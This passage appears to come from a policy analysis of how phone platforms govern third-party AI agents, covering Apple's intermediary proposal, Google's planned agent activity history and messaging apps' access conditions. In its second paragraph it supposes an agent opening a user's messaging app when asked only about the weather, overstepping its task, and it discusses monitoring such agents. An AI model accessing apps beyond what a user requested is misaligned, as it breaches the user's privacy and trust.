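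A common intermediary is the only arrangement in the table that still helps after a reviewer has admitted an honest but vulnerable agent, so Apple's proposal is more valuable than the dispute over its 18-month plan suggests. Regulators could accept the design but require that Siri AI use it too, that outsiders can inspect it, and that rivals get access at the same time as Siri. These conditions would delay Siri AI for everyone, as Apple would probably point out, but because the delay would affect Apple too, it would have a reason to finish the work quickly.

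Some limits on all agents are much simpler to build. Google's *Android’s Agentic Future* describes a planned history that will show users which AI assistants were active in the last 24 hours and which apps they used. Ana could notice that her agent had used her messaging app when she had only asked about the weather. The history wouldn't stop a theft, but it would help her decide whether to keep the agent. It also doesn't require Google to judge a competitor.

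Messaging companies also have a say, though it may be all or nothing. Daring Fireball reads the Android decision as requiring an app that offers its data to one system-level assistant to offer it to all of them. If so, Signal could not open its chats only to agents that run entirely on the phone, even if its users wanted that. It would have to accept every agent that Google's scheme admits or continue to refuse them all. Letting app makers set their own published conditions, such as on-device processing, would give them a reason to open up to the safer agents. Meta would need closer supervision than Signal with that freedom, because it could write conditions that only Meta AI met.
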